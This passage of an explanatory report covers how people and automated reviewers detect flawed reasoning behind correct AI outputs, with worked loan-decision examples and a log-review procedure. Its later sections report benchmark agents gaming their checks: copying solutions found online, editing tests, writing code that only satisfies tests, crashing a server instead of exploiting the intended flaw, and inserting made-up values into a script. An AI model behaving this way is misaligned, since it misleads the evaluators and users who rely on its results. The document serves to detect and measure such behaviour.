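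On 9 July 2026 the publishers accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and asked the court to punish it. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, and to treat it as established that the logs contain, or would have shown, substantial copying. Their main evidence is an OpenAI employee's testimony, but the public version of the motion blacks out what he admitted, so outsiders cannot check whether his words support the accusation. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in Crane-Newman's *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI*, which appeared in the *Daily News*, one of the plaintiffs. In August OpenAI told the court that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

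OpenAI's chronology of the case runs to 30 October 2026 and lists no decision on the motion, though it mostly records events that favour the company. The publishers have also asked Judge Stein to decide the case in their favour without a trial. The Standard's *NYT alleges Microsoft, OpenAI knew using news content was theft* (2026) reported in September that a ruling on that request was not expected until 2027.

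## What users notice and what they report

The loan officer who confirmed Anna Keller's refusal never opened the credit file. Experiments suggest that people who do look at the evidence tend to judge the reasoning more favorably when they like the conclusion.

### Judging a decision by its result

Psychologists call this tendency *outcome bias*. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man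 died, although the physician knew the same facts in both versions.

Each student rated both versions, and many said they remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably made the bias look smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure.

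People who believe that outcomes should not count still show the bias. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether the outcome should make a difference. Seven said it should not, but it affected their ratings anyway. Four of the eight were sure they had ignored the outcome, yet each had rated the successes higher. In the replication, only 44 people, about 6%, said that the outcome should not count, and they showed the bias too. Aiyer and colleagues asked this after the rating, so some people may have been defending the ratings they had just given.

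The result of an option that nobody took can also affect how people judge a decision. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man chooses a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if they learned that it would have won. A loan officer who hears that a refused applicant later defaulted elsewhere may likewise judge the refusal more favorably, whatever the reason for it was.

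Results are sometimes fair evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey point out that someone who does not know what the decision maker knew can reasonably suspect a bad decision after a bad result. Likewise, a user who sees only an AI system's right answer can take it as a sign of a good decision. A reviewer who has the whole log has much better evidence, but may read it less critically because the answer is right.

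### Finding a flaw when asked to look

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people find flaws in AI reasoning. Each of 800 online participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a step that the verdict depended on, made one step contradict another, or added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the model.

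A reviewer's *detection rate* is the share of flawed cases that the reviewer flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound cases that the reviewer wrongly flags. Overall, participants detected 39.4% of the omissions, 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the invented details, with a false-alarm rate of 15.5%. But the researchers had given each situation a right verdict for some participants and a wrong one for others, and the overall rates hide a large difference between the two:

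| Reasoning | Flagged when the verdict was right | Flagged when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Step omitted | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

A "right" verdict here is one that matches the label in the benchmark the situations came from, which reflects what its annotators agreed on.

In the middle column, which applies to right answers with wrong reasons, participants missed more than two-thirds of the omissions and nearly half of the contradictions. When the verdict was wrong, they flagged more of everything, including 27% of the sound reasoning. Park and colleagues suggest that some of them treated their disagreement with the verdict as proof of an error in the reasoning.

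People seem to need more convincing to report an error when the verdict is right, but they aren't necessarily less able to see one. Participants flagged omissions more often than sound reasoning, by 27 percentage points when the verdict was right and 21 points when it was wrong. For contradictions, the gaps were 51 and 55 points, respectively. So participants could tell flawed reasoning from sound reasoning about as well in both conditions.

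Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). Participants who missed a flaw trusted the model almost as much as those who read sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale). Trust was 1.99 among those who found the flaw.

Omissions are hard to spot because the reader has no sentence to object to. Some may not be real flaws, since a reader can take a missing step as too obvious to write down. Park and colleagues accept that this may have lowered the detection rate. They also found that omissions were the most common error in six models' untampered reasoning. In Keller's log entry, the agent never wrote that it had matched the credit file to her date of birth, and a reader who assumes it checked will find nothing wrong with the trace.

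Moral judgments about pictures are very different from loan decisions. A bank's reviewers would have training that Park's participants lacked, and they would read hundreds of similar entries, most of them sound, whereas the participants read one.

### The formats people prefer

The way a log presents reasoning also affects what people find in it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 answer arithmetic, logic and factual questions in six formats. They kept only the questions it answered correctly in all six, inserted one error into some of the traces, and asked 50 people recruited in university classes to find the faulty step.

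| Format | Chosen as most helpful overall | Picked the right step | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 of 50 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
| Plain steps | 11 of 50 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0 of 50 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 |
| A plan, then the solution | 13 of 50 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
| A series of smaller questions | 11 of 50 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
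| A general template, then the solution | 7 of 50 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

The other five participants saw no difference between the formats. The most popular format, which begins with a plan, was among the worst for locating the error. When participants picked out a step in a flawed trace, they chose the right one 57% of the time with this format and 95% with plain steps.

Lim and colleagues also emphasise that two of the popular formats produced the most false alarms, but the difference was five responses against two, which could easily be chance. Preferences did sometimes match performance. More participants named the series of smaller questions than any other format as the one that made errors easiest to locate, and they did locate 19 of 21 with it. A bank deciding how to display its agent's reasoning would learn more from planting a few errors and seeing which ones its officers find than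 from asking them which layout they like.

In every format, participants noticed that something was wrong in 92% to 96% of the flawed traces, far more than in Park and colleagues' study. The traces had only about four steps each, many of them sums or facts that a reader could check. The researchers also invited participants to name a faulty step and counted "I cannot determine" as noticing an error.

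A more basic reason not to apply this rate to right answers is that Lim and colleagues do not say whether the answers were still correct after they inserted the errors. In 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the format, participants who picked out a step in a flawed trace thought the error affected the final answer. If they were right, most of these traces led to wrong answers, which could themselves have alerted participants to the flawed reasoning.

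### What a trace does to people's judgment of the answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not easily check the answer for themselves. High-school graduates judged a model's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, half of which the model had got wrong. Each participant saw eight problems and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were 25 people in each of five groups, and each group saw something different alongside the answer:

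| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. This contradicts the conclusion in the paper's abstract that traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. The figures support that conclusion only for the one-sided argument.

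The participants judged the answers, and nobody asked them whether the reasoning was sound. If a trace makes a right answer more convincing, a flawed trace may do so too. People who found traces helpful accepted 87% of the answers that came with one, and 56% of their judgments were correct. People who found them unhelpful accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgments were correct. A trace that reads well may therefore discourage users from looking closely enough to find its flaws.

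### Which step mattered

A user who finds a false statement in a trace may assume that it caused the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences influenced later ones. They took traces from two open models working on simple arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. They counted the deleted sentence as an influence if the rewritten one clearly differed in meaning from the original. They then showed 80 people with university degrees four earlier sentences and asked them to pick the only one that had influenced the later sentence.

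Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best of them scored 48%. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference, and people who took longer over a question did no better.

One question shows why the task is so hard. In a problem about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, the model writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model began a different line of work. Deleting an earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint, which is the natural choice, had no such effect, presumably because the figure was still in the problem.

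This is a strict and rather odd test of understanding. A sentence containing essential information can fail it if the same information appears elsewhere, and a change in the model's next sentence need not change its final answer. People may still be able to recognise a false statement, but the result suggests that a form for reporting flaws should ask users only what is wrong and where. Someone who can rerun the decision should check whether the flaw produced the answer.

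Participants also made the same mistakes as one another. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that choice was correct only 40% of the time. Agreement between two users is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

### What a flag is worth

A bank that receives a flag wants to know how likely it is to be correct. This depends on the detection rate *d*, the false-alarm rate *f*, and the share *p* of right answers that are flawed:

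share of flags that are correct = *p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 right answers rest on flawed reasoning (*p* = 20%) and one person reviews each answer. At Park and colleagues' overall rates for omissions, reviewers flag 39.4% of the 200 answers with flawed reasoning (about 79) and 15.5% of the 800 with sound reasoning (124). Only 79 of the 203 flags, or 39%, are correct.

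The bank could give each answer to two reviewers and act only when both flag it. If the reviewers judge independently, both will flag 15.5% of the flawed answers (0.394 × 0.394) and 2.4% of the sound ones. About 62% of these double flags will be correct, but they will cover only 31 of the 200 flawed answers.

Those overall rates mix right and wrong verdicts, however, and the bank is reviewing right answers. The detection rate for omissions in that case was 31% and the false-alarm rate 4%, which changes the picture considerably:

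| Rates used | Rule for acting | Flagged answers per 1,000 | Correct flags | Flawed answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All verdicts | One reviewer flags | 203 | 39% | 39% |
| All verdicts | Both reviewers flag | 50 | 62% | 16% |
| Right verdicts | One reviewer flags | 94 | 66% | 31% |
| Right verdicts | Both reviewers flag | 20 | 94% | 10% |
| Right verdicts | Either of two flags | 168 | 63% | 52% |

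People flag right answers less often, but when they do, they are more likely to have found a real flaw. Because false alarms are so rare, the bank would do better to investigate when either of two reviewers flags an answer than to wait for both. This catches 52% of the flawed answers, and the flags are nearly as reliable as a single reviewer's.

The 4% is a rough figure. If Park and colleagues' participants were spread evenly over the conditions, it comes from about four people in 100, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%. About 80% of a single reviewer's flags would be correct at the 2% rate, and about 44% at the 10% rate.

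The share of right answers that rest on flawed reasoning matters just as much. If only 20 of the 1,000 right answers do, reviewers with the same rates would raise about six correct flags and 39 false ones, so roughly one flag in seven would be correct. Staff who find that most flagged decisions are sound may start closing flags unread. A bank can reduce this risk by directing reviewers to the kinds of decision in which it has found flaws before.

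The figures for two reviewers also depend on the reviewers judging independently, but Levy and colleagues' participants often misread a trace in the same way. If one reviewer is misled by an odd but harmless sentence, the next may be too. If the second reviewer always agreed with the first, the second flag would add no information.

All these calculations assume that someone reads every answer looking for errors, as Park and colleagues paid people to do. If only one user in 50 reads the trace behind a right answer, the 94 flags from single reviewers would fall to about two.

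### Buttons, appeals and flaw reports

Most flags in ordinary use come from people who weren't asked to look for errors, and the channel they use affects what they report. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below each reply. These are quick to use, so they collect many responses, but a click gives one rating for the answer, the working and the tone together. If a user asks for 15% of 80 and the chatbot correctly answers 12, but the working shows 80 multiplied by 0.2, the user would probably press thumbs-up or nothing. A thumbs-up would be recorded as satisfaction, and either way the provider would have no sign of the error.

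An appeal contains more information because the person has to explain what is wrong. But people usually appeal when they want a different result. Keller might well appeal, because the reason she received is false. A bank employee would then find that her debts are too high anyway and uphold the refusal. If the appeal form only has a field for "upheld" or "overturned", the bank will count her case as a correct decision, and the wrong credit file will not appear in its statistics. The form needs a second field that records whether the original reason was true.

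Keller is at least unhappy with her result. Suppose the agent reads a stranger's clean credit file and approves an applicant who can in fact afford the loan. The applicant gets the money and the bank gets its repayments, so neither has reason to complain. Such approvals may be as common as refusals like Keller's, but almost nobody will report them.

Complaints understate how often flawed reasoning leads to right outcomes. Suppose a lender's agent reads the wrong file in 500 cases, and the outcome is right in 400 of them and wrong in 100. If 20% of the people with wrong outcomes complain but only 1% of those with right outcomes do, the lender receives 20 complaints about wrong outcomes and four about right ones. Right outcomes then make up a sixth of the complaints but four-fifths of the flawed decisions. Similarly, Baron and Hershey noticed that governments rarely set up inquiries into policies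 that turned out well.

A *flaw report* is a fuller account, like the reports that security researchers send to software companies. It describes what the system did, how to reproduce it and why it matters. People who write flaw reports are often looking for faults, so they may report one even when the answer is right. For example, a researcher could report that a medical chatbot gives the correct diagnosis from the answer options alone. But these reports take time and skill, and few ordinary users will write one about an answer that served them well. The provider also has to accept reports about correct outputs. A form that requires an example of a harmful or false output would exclude the report about the medical chatbot.

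### Wikipedia's public list of mistakes

Public reporting can work well when users know the subject and can see one another's reports. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) describes a system that scored Wikipedia edits by how likely they were to be damaging, so that volunteers could check the suspicious ones first. After the team launched it on the Italian Wikipedia, an editor, Rotpunkt, set up a public page where others could list the system's mistakes, with a section for harmless edits it had marked as damaging.

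Within hours, the editors saw patterns in the mistakes and began sorting them under headings, including one for corrections to the verb "to have". The Italian for "has" is *ha*, which ORES treated as laughter because vandals on many Wikipedias write "ha" in English. The team took the word off the Italian list of informal terms, kept "hahaha", and released a version that did clearly better. Grouping the mistakes exposed the reason for them, whereas a single report of a wrongly marked edit would have looked like an ordinary error.

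The editors found this flaw because it produced wrong outcomes. The same rule must also have helped ORES catch some real vandalism in English, but nobody would have listed those edits as mistakes. This suggests that when an applicant proves the agent wrongly refused them because of a stranger's credit file, the lender should search its log for the same fault in decisions that nobody complained about.

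A volunteer at the Basque Wikipedia came closer to flagging the reasoning itself. After a year of using a model that rated article quality, the volunteer noticed that it seemed to give too much weight to category links, which place an article in a subject group, and asked the team to remove them from the model. The new version scored slightly worse on the team's formal measures of accuracy, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have rejected it, but editors said it matched their own idea of quality better.

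ORES users could also test a suspicion before reporting it, by changing one input and asking for a new score. In an example from Halfaker and Geiger, ORES gave an edit a 6% chance of being damaging if a registered editor had made it and 9% if an unregistered editor had. It classified the edit as harmless either way, so a user who saw only the classification could not have told that the editor's status affected the score.

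A later tool for auditing ORES shows how easily an audit can miss right answers reached through wrong reasoning. *ORES-Inspect* (2024) covers the 35.6 million non-bot edits made to the English Wikipedia in 2019. It directs auditors to two groups: edits that ORES predicted were damaging but nobody reversed within a year, and edits that it predicted were harmless but somebody did reverse. This finds wrong predictions efficiently because it skips the many cases in which ORES and the editors agreed, but those cases include the right predictions that ORES made for bad reasons.

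Wikipedia's editors had advantages that most users lack. They could all see the edits, they knew the language and the site's rules better than the engineers did, and the engineers answered them. A bank's applicants cannot read one another's files, so none of them could have grouped Keller's case with the other 11.

### Getting more flags on right answers

Asking about the reasoning separately doesn't ensure that people notice its flaws. Park and colleagues asked participants about errors in the reasoning before asking whether they agreed with the verdict, yet participants still missed 69% of the omissions behind right verdicts. Some experimental evidence suggests that what people consider first affects their judgment. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others in which people showed less outcome bias if the researchers drew attention to the decision maker's intentions before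 asking for an evaluation. An AI agent may not have intentions in the same sense, but a form could make reviewers go through the evidence first. For Keller's refusal, reviewers could identify which facts the agent relied on and where each one came from before judging whether the decision was sound.

A stronger measure is to hide the outcome while the reviewer judges the process. The reviewer would see only the application, the tool results and the trace without its conclusion. The bank would have to hide the decision, because people are less critical of decisions they agree with, and any later news of how it turned out, because of outcome bias. Once the judgment of the process is recorded and locked, the reviewer can look at the decision and record whether any flaw they found could have changed it.

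This should work in principle, but none of these experiments tested it. Neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues included a group that saw no outcome, and all of Park and colleagues' participants saw the verdict. Hiding the verdict is also difficult. A trace containing the line "the credit file shows a default in June 2025" reveals the decision to anyone who knows the lending policy.

Park and colleagues suggest that a user's disagreement with the model could trigger a closer audit of its reasoning, though they have not tested this. It would find wrong answers with little effort, but users seldom disagree with right ones, so a deployer that relied on it would mostly miss right answers reached through wrong reasoning. To find those, the deployer also has to review a random sample of decisions that nobody has questioned.

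Changing what reviewers see may help a little. In Palod and colleagues' study, showing arguments for and against the answer was the only addition that both raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by more than a few points. Acceptance of wrong answers fell from 54% to 47%, a difference of roughly seven judgments, since each group made about 100 judgments of each kind. Participants who saw the full trace were just as accurate overall. A summary of the case against a decision could still be useful in a log if it names specific evidence, such as a date of birth that does not match.

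The tone of the reasoning is easier to change. Park and colleagues reworded the reasoning with phrases such as "without doubt" for some participants and "perhaps" for others. People reported an error in 41% of the confident versions and 50% of the hedged ones, although their agreement and trust hardly differed. These percentages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so some of the extra reports may have been false alarms. Words like "clearly" add no evidence, so a deployer could still remove them from the reasons it shows to reviewers and keep the original text in the log.

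People may also report more if they learn what became of their last flag. The Italian editors did learn this, because the engineers fixed the fault they had reported, but nobody compared them with a group that heard nothing back. Feedback could also improve the flags, because a user who learns that a suspicious sentence was harmless is less likely to flag the next one like it. The reply has to deal with the reason and the result separately. The bank should tell Keller that the default belonged to someone else and that it has corrected its record, but that the refusal stands because her debt payments would exceed 40% of her income. If the letter said only "decision upheld", she would conclude that reporting the mistake was pointless.

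## Searching logs for shortcuts with automated reviewers

People rarely report right answers, so an organisation that wants to know which of its right answers came from unsound reasoning has to search its own logs. Reading them all by hand is seldom practical, because the log of a single agent's run can exceed 10,000 words. An *automated reviewer* is a language model that reads logs and labels them according to a *rubric*, a written set of instructions. It can read every log, but it also makes mistakes, which someone has to measure.

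### The procedure

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) brings together the methods of evaluators at AISI, CAISI, METR and several other organisations. Kirgis and colleagues reduce log analysis to four principles, which fit the seven steps and add detail on relating the labels to outcomes.

A search needs a question specific enough for reviewers to label logs consistently, such as "In which correct decisions did the agent skip the affordability calculation?" "Did the agent cheat?" is too vague. The question also determines which mistakes matter most. When searching for coding agents that delete databases, the main concern is missed cases, because there will be few flags and a person can check each one. Reporting how common a behaviour is requires keeping both missed cases and false alarms low.

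Next, the organisation checks that the logs are complete enough to answer the question, removes unfinished runs, and adds any missing information the reviewer will need, such as the official solution to a task.

People then read a sample. Dubois and colleagues recommend a mixture of passes and failures, and of long and short logs. They also suggest reading successes that took suspiciously few steps and hard tasks solved by a model that failed easier ones, which are both especially good places to look for shortcuts. Keyword searches help at this stage but miss a lot. In the paper's worked example, the researchers searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find hacking challenges that a model had refused to attempt. They found a few refusals, but models also worded refusals in many other ways.

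People use what they learn from the sample to revise the rubric. CAISI deliberately started with overly broad rules, under which the reviewers flagged any internet search or any successful solution that differed from the official one. Staff read the flags and narrowed the rules. When reviewer models disagreed about a log, staff looked for an unclear rule and rewrote it. The reviewers did best when the rubric gave concrete examples of what to flag and what to ignore.

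The reviewer can then label all the logs. Dubois and colleagues advise asking it to give an explanation before the label and to cite the line of the log that supports the label, because reviewers sometimes report things that are not there. They also suggest splitting long logs, since models tend to miss details in the middle. Some reviewers have started doing the task in the log instead of labelling the log, so the prompt has to make clear where the log begins and ends.

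To check how accurate the reviewer's labels are, people label some logs that nobody used in writing the rubric, preferably without seeing the reviewer's labels. They have to include logs that the reviewer did not flag, or they won't find out what it misses. In the refusal example, the reviewer's labels were correct for 99.0% of 400 samples. But refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so this result doesn't show how well a reviewer would find shortcuts. It is still unclear how many logs people should check; the researchers chose a quarter of their data. Anyone who switches reviewer models has to repeat the check.

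The last step is to compare the labels with the outcomes. If a reviewer finds 40 shortcuts in 1,000 runs and 38 are in runs that failed anyway, shortcuts have hardly affected the score. The figure to report for right answers with wrong reasoning is the share of right outcomes labeled as shortcuts.

### A rubric for shortcuts

A short rubric for the bank's loan decisions might read:

1. Compare the decision with the reference decision. If it is wrong, label the log "wrong outcome" and stop.
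2. Check that the log contains the full instructions and every tool result. If not, label it "cannot tell" and stop.
3. List each fact that the instructions require the agent to establish, and cite the line where it did so. If every fact has a line, label the log "no shortcut" and stop.
4. For each missing fact, look for something the agent used instead, such as an earlier answer, a guess or a cue that has no bearing on the decision. Cite the line. If there is nothing, label the log "other flaw" and stop.
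5. If the instructions allow the substitute, label the log "no shortcut". Otherwise, label it "correct, but by a shortcut".

Here is an invented log to try it on:

| Line | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions: calculate debt payments as a share of income from the documents in this application, and refuse if above 40%; check the credit file, and refuse if it shows a default in the past three years |
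| 2 | Application: David Moreau, born 5 May 1979; €8,000 over 36 months at €245 a month; income €3,100 a month; existing debt payments €600 a month |
| 3 | Credit-file search by name and date of birth: one file, same date of birth, no defaults |
| 4 | Search of past decisions by name and date of birth: approved in March 2026, debt payments 29% of income |
| 5 | Trace: "Debt payments are 29% of income, below the 40% limit, and there are no defaults." |
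| 6 | Output: approve |

Moreau's debt payments would be €845 a month, or 27.3% of his income, and he has no defaults, so approval is right. At step 2, the reviewer finds that the log is complete. At step 3, it can cite line 3 for the credit file but finds no line where the agent calculated the share of income. At step 4, it finds in line 4 that the agent used the 29% from March instead. The instructions require the agent to use the documents in this application, so the reviewer labels the decision "correct, but by a shortcut". If Moreau had taken out a large loan since March, the agent might still have approved him based on the old figure.

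Under the draft, a reviewer could pass the log in Anna Keller's case by citing the agent's credit-file search as the line that established her history, even though the file belonged to someone else. To prevent this, the bank would have to add to step 3 that each fact must concern the right person and the right date. It is hard to think of every such condition in advance, so people read logs both before and after writing the rubric. The "other flaw" label also helps, because it collects cases that the rubric does not cover.

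### How many logs to read

If 1% of right decisions rest on a shortcut, the chance that none of *n* random logs contains one is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 299 logs, so a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one shortcut.

Reading the log of a flawed decision doesn't help if the reviewer misses the flaw. A reviewer that detects 40% of flaws, about the rate at which Park and colleagues' participants found omissions, has a 0.4% chance of finding one in each log it reads. It needs to read 748 logs for the same 95% chance of finding at least one.

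| Share of decisions that are flawed | Logs needed if the reviewer detects every flaw | Logs needed if it detects 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,488 |

A bank can review fewer logs by sampling the decisions where it expects faults. Suppose again that it refuses 5,000 applications in a year, 600 of them for a recent default, and that in 12 of those 600 the agent read a stranger's credit file. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 12, the bank would need about 1,100 logs from all its refusals but only about 130 from the refusals for default. But a targeted sample cannot reveal faults in the decisions it leaves out.

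Finding a flaw also takes far fewer logs than measuring how common it is. If three of 299 random logs are flawed, the best estimate is 1%, but the true share could easily be from 0.2% to 3%.

The main advantage of an automated reviewer for finding rare behaviour is that it can read every log. Spot checks cover only some of the logs, and CAISI warns that they may miss cheating as a result.

### What CAISI's search found

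The search of old logs that produced CAISI's figures on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified also covered CVE-Bench. People confirmed every successful shortcut in the counts, but CAISI accepts that the tool may have missed others.

| Benchmark | Shortcuts that earned a pass | Attempts that never worked |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking challenges | Finding the solution online: GPT-5 three times, o3 once | Guessing the hidden string: all 14 models |
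| SWE-bench Verified, 498 software bugs | Reading a newer version of the code: o3 twice. Code that only satisfied the tests: o4-mini five times | Editing the tests: five models, on up to eight tasks each |
| CVE-Bench, 15 security flaws | Causing the required effect without using the flaw: at least five models | Editing a local copy of the target's code: at least seven models |

CAISI concludes that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks and that attempts were much more common. CVE-Bench looks like the exception. Its agents have to exploit a particular security flaw and prove it by causing an effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. GPT-4o instead kept sending the server random data until it went down, and the scoring system recorded a success because it checked only the effect.

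This was not clearly cheating, because CAISI's instructions had not required the agents to use the specified flaw. CAISI has since added that requirement and narrowed a ban on looking up "any additional information" about the flaw. Agents may now download the software's source code, as human security researchers often would, but they still may not look up analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. The clearer rules also reduced the reviewers' false alarms. In the loan rubric, the reviewer would have the same difficulty judging step 5 if the bank had never told the agent whether it could reuse old calculations.

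### What the other searches found

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and used an automated reviewer on the logs from four of the benchmarks. In one of the four, CORE-Bench, agents have to reproduce the results of scientific papers by running the papers' code. One agent could not run a simulation, so it guessed which methods would use the most energy and have the shortest waiting time, based on how methods of those types usually perform. Another agent edited a script to insert values it had made up.

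On AssistantBench, which tests web research, the reviewer found eight cases in which an agent came across the answer in the benchmark's dataset or in a paper. Kapoor and colleagues describe three examples, and in two of them the agent carried on without using the answer. A log flagged for "found the answer" therefore still needs a check of whether the agent used it.

In the same study, one rubric for AssistantBench looked for answers the agent gave without finding all the evidence. For example, an agent found the closest bar and stated that it had wheelchair access without checking. The reviewer flagged 67% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Kapoor and colleagues emphasise the first figure, but the second is more relevant to right answers than the eight cases are. People checked 49 of the flags and agreed with 87% of them. If the flags on successful runs were equally accurate, about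 39% of the successes included a claim the agent had not properly supported.

The search also exposed a data leak in τ-Bench Airline, which tests customer service agents. The benchmark's official software included an agent that saw example conversations before each task, and some of the examples came from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent, and they discarded the results. They acknowledge that without the search, they might have published inflated scores.

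UK AISI reviewed 6,390 logs from nine models, which had ten attempts at each of 71 hacking challenges. Staff read a selection of failed attempts, then used software to count messages and tool calls in all the logs, and finally used keyword searches and a language model to examine some of them. They found that one model had refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It sent its refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its score was therefore a poor measure of whether it could have solved those challenges.

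This review was better suited to finding unfair failures than undeserved successes, because the logs that staff read by hand were all failures. Staff also looked for logs so short that the model must have guessed the answer or the grading must have broken. They found none, but this check would have missed a model that took a shortcut after 20 steps. They also assumed the language model's labels were accurate without validating them.

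### Right conduct marked wrong

Logs can also show that an outcome check marked a sound decision as wrong. Kirgis and colleagues found many such cases when they examined τ-Bench Airline. In this benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow the airline's written policy. The main score is the share of tasks that an agent would complete correctly five times in a row.

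They started with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that the more capable agents failed more often, since both patterns suggest a fault in the test. They used these tasks to write a five-step rubric that is nearly the reverse of the loan rubric. The reviewer checks that the run failed, that the agent followed the policy and that it did what the customer asked. If all three are true, the reviewer looks for a fault in the answer key, the database or the customer's instructions, and labels the log only if that fault best explains the failure.

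People then checked every task and found errors in 25 of the 50. In nine tasks, the expected actions broke the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a booking without a valid reason. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, a tool or the grading. Removing these 25 tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Looking for faulty tasks among the failures and removing them tends to raise scores, so some increase was likely. But the two averages imply that the agents scored only about 1.6% on the 25 faulty tasks, and the specific errors in those tasks are a good explanation for the low score. The few passes on them are also suspect, because when the answer key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids, an agent can pass only by breaking the policy.

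Kirgis and colleagues then looked at 13 of the valid tasks, in which the customer presses for something the policy does not allow. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo succeeded five times in a row at similar rates, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in to the customer, a difference that an airline comparing only those scores would have missed.

### Detection and false alarms

The same study tested two automated reviewers against the researchers' labels. It also compared those labels with an earlier check of the tasks by people at Amazon.

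| Reviewer | Faulty tasks flagged, of 25 | Sound tasks wrongly flagged, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23 (92%) | 12 (48%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 (96%) | 9 (36%) |
| Amazon's team | 20 (80%) | 4 (16%) |

The models missed very little but raised many false alarms. Their measured detection rates may be somewhat too high, because the researchers checked the tasks after they had an initial set of automated labels. The researchers' labels are also open to dispute, since the two human teams agreed on only 41 of the 50 tasks. Claude agreed with the researchers on 40.

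These false-alarm rates were tolerable because half of the tasks were faulty. In a set of 1,000 logs of which 10 are flawed, a reviewer with Claude's rates would flag nearly all 10, along with about 356 sound ones. Only one flag in 38 would be correct. A bank could still use such a reviewer to narrow the 1,000 logs to 366 for people to read, but not to report how many of its decisions are flawed.

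Acting only when both models flag a log would help less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Both models wrongly flagged the same seven sound tasks, compared with about four expected under independence. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some of the same things mislead both models, as happened with Levy and colleagues' human participants.

Kapoor and colleagues' reviewer did better on narrower questions. For three of its rubrics, people agreed with 87%, 94% and 100% of the flags they checked. But none of these rubrics was for cheating, and the researchers did not measure how many cases the reviewer missed, because finding them means reading long, unflagged logs.

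An automated reviewer may miss many flawed logs even when people check some of the unflagged ones and find no flaws. Suppose a reviewer flags 100 of 5,000 logs and people confirm 50 of the flags. They then read 299 of the 4,900 unflagged logs and find nothing wrong. As many as 1% of the unflagged logs, or 49, could still be flawed, so the reviewer might have caught nearly every flaw or only about half of them.

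### Whether a correct answer sways the reviewer

Park and colleagues' participants were less likely to report an error when they agreed with the verdict. Automated reviewers may have a similar weakness. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists it among known biases as "fallacy oversight", in which a model ignores faulty steps because the result is correct. Its example is the argument that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because 3.8 has fewer digits.

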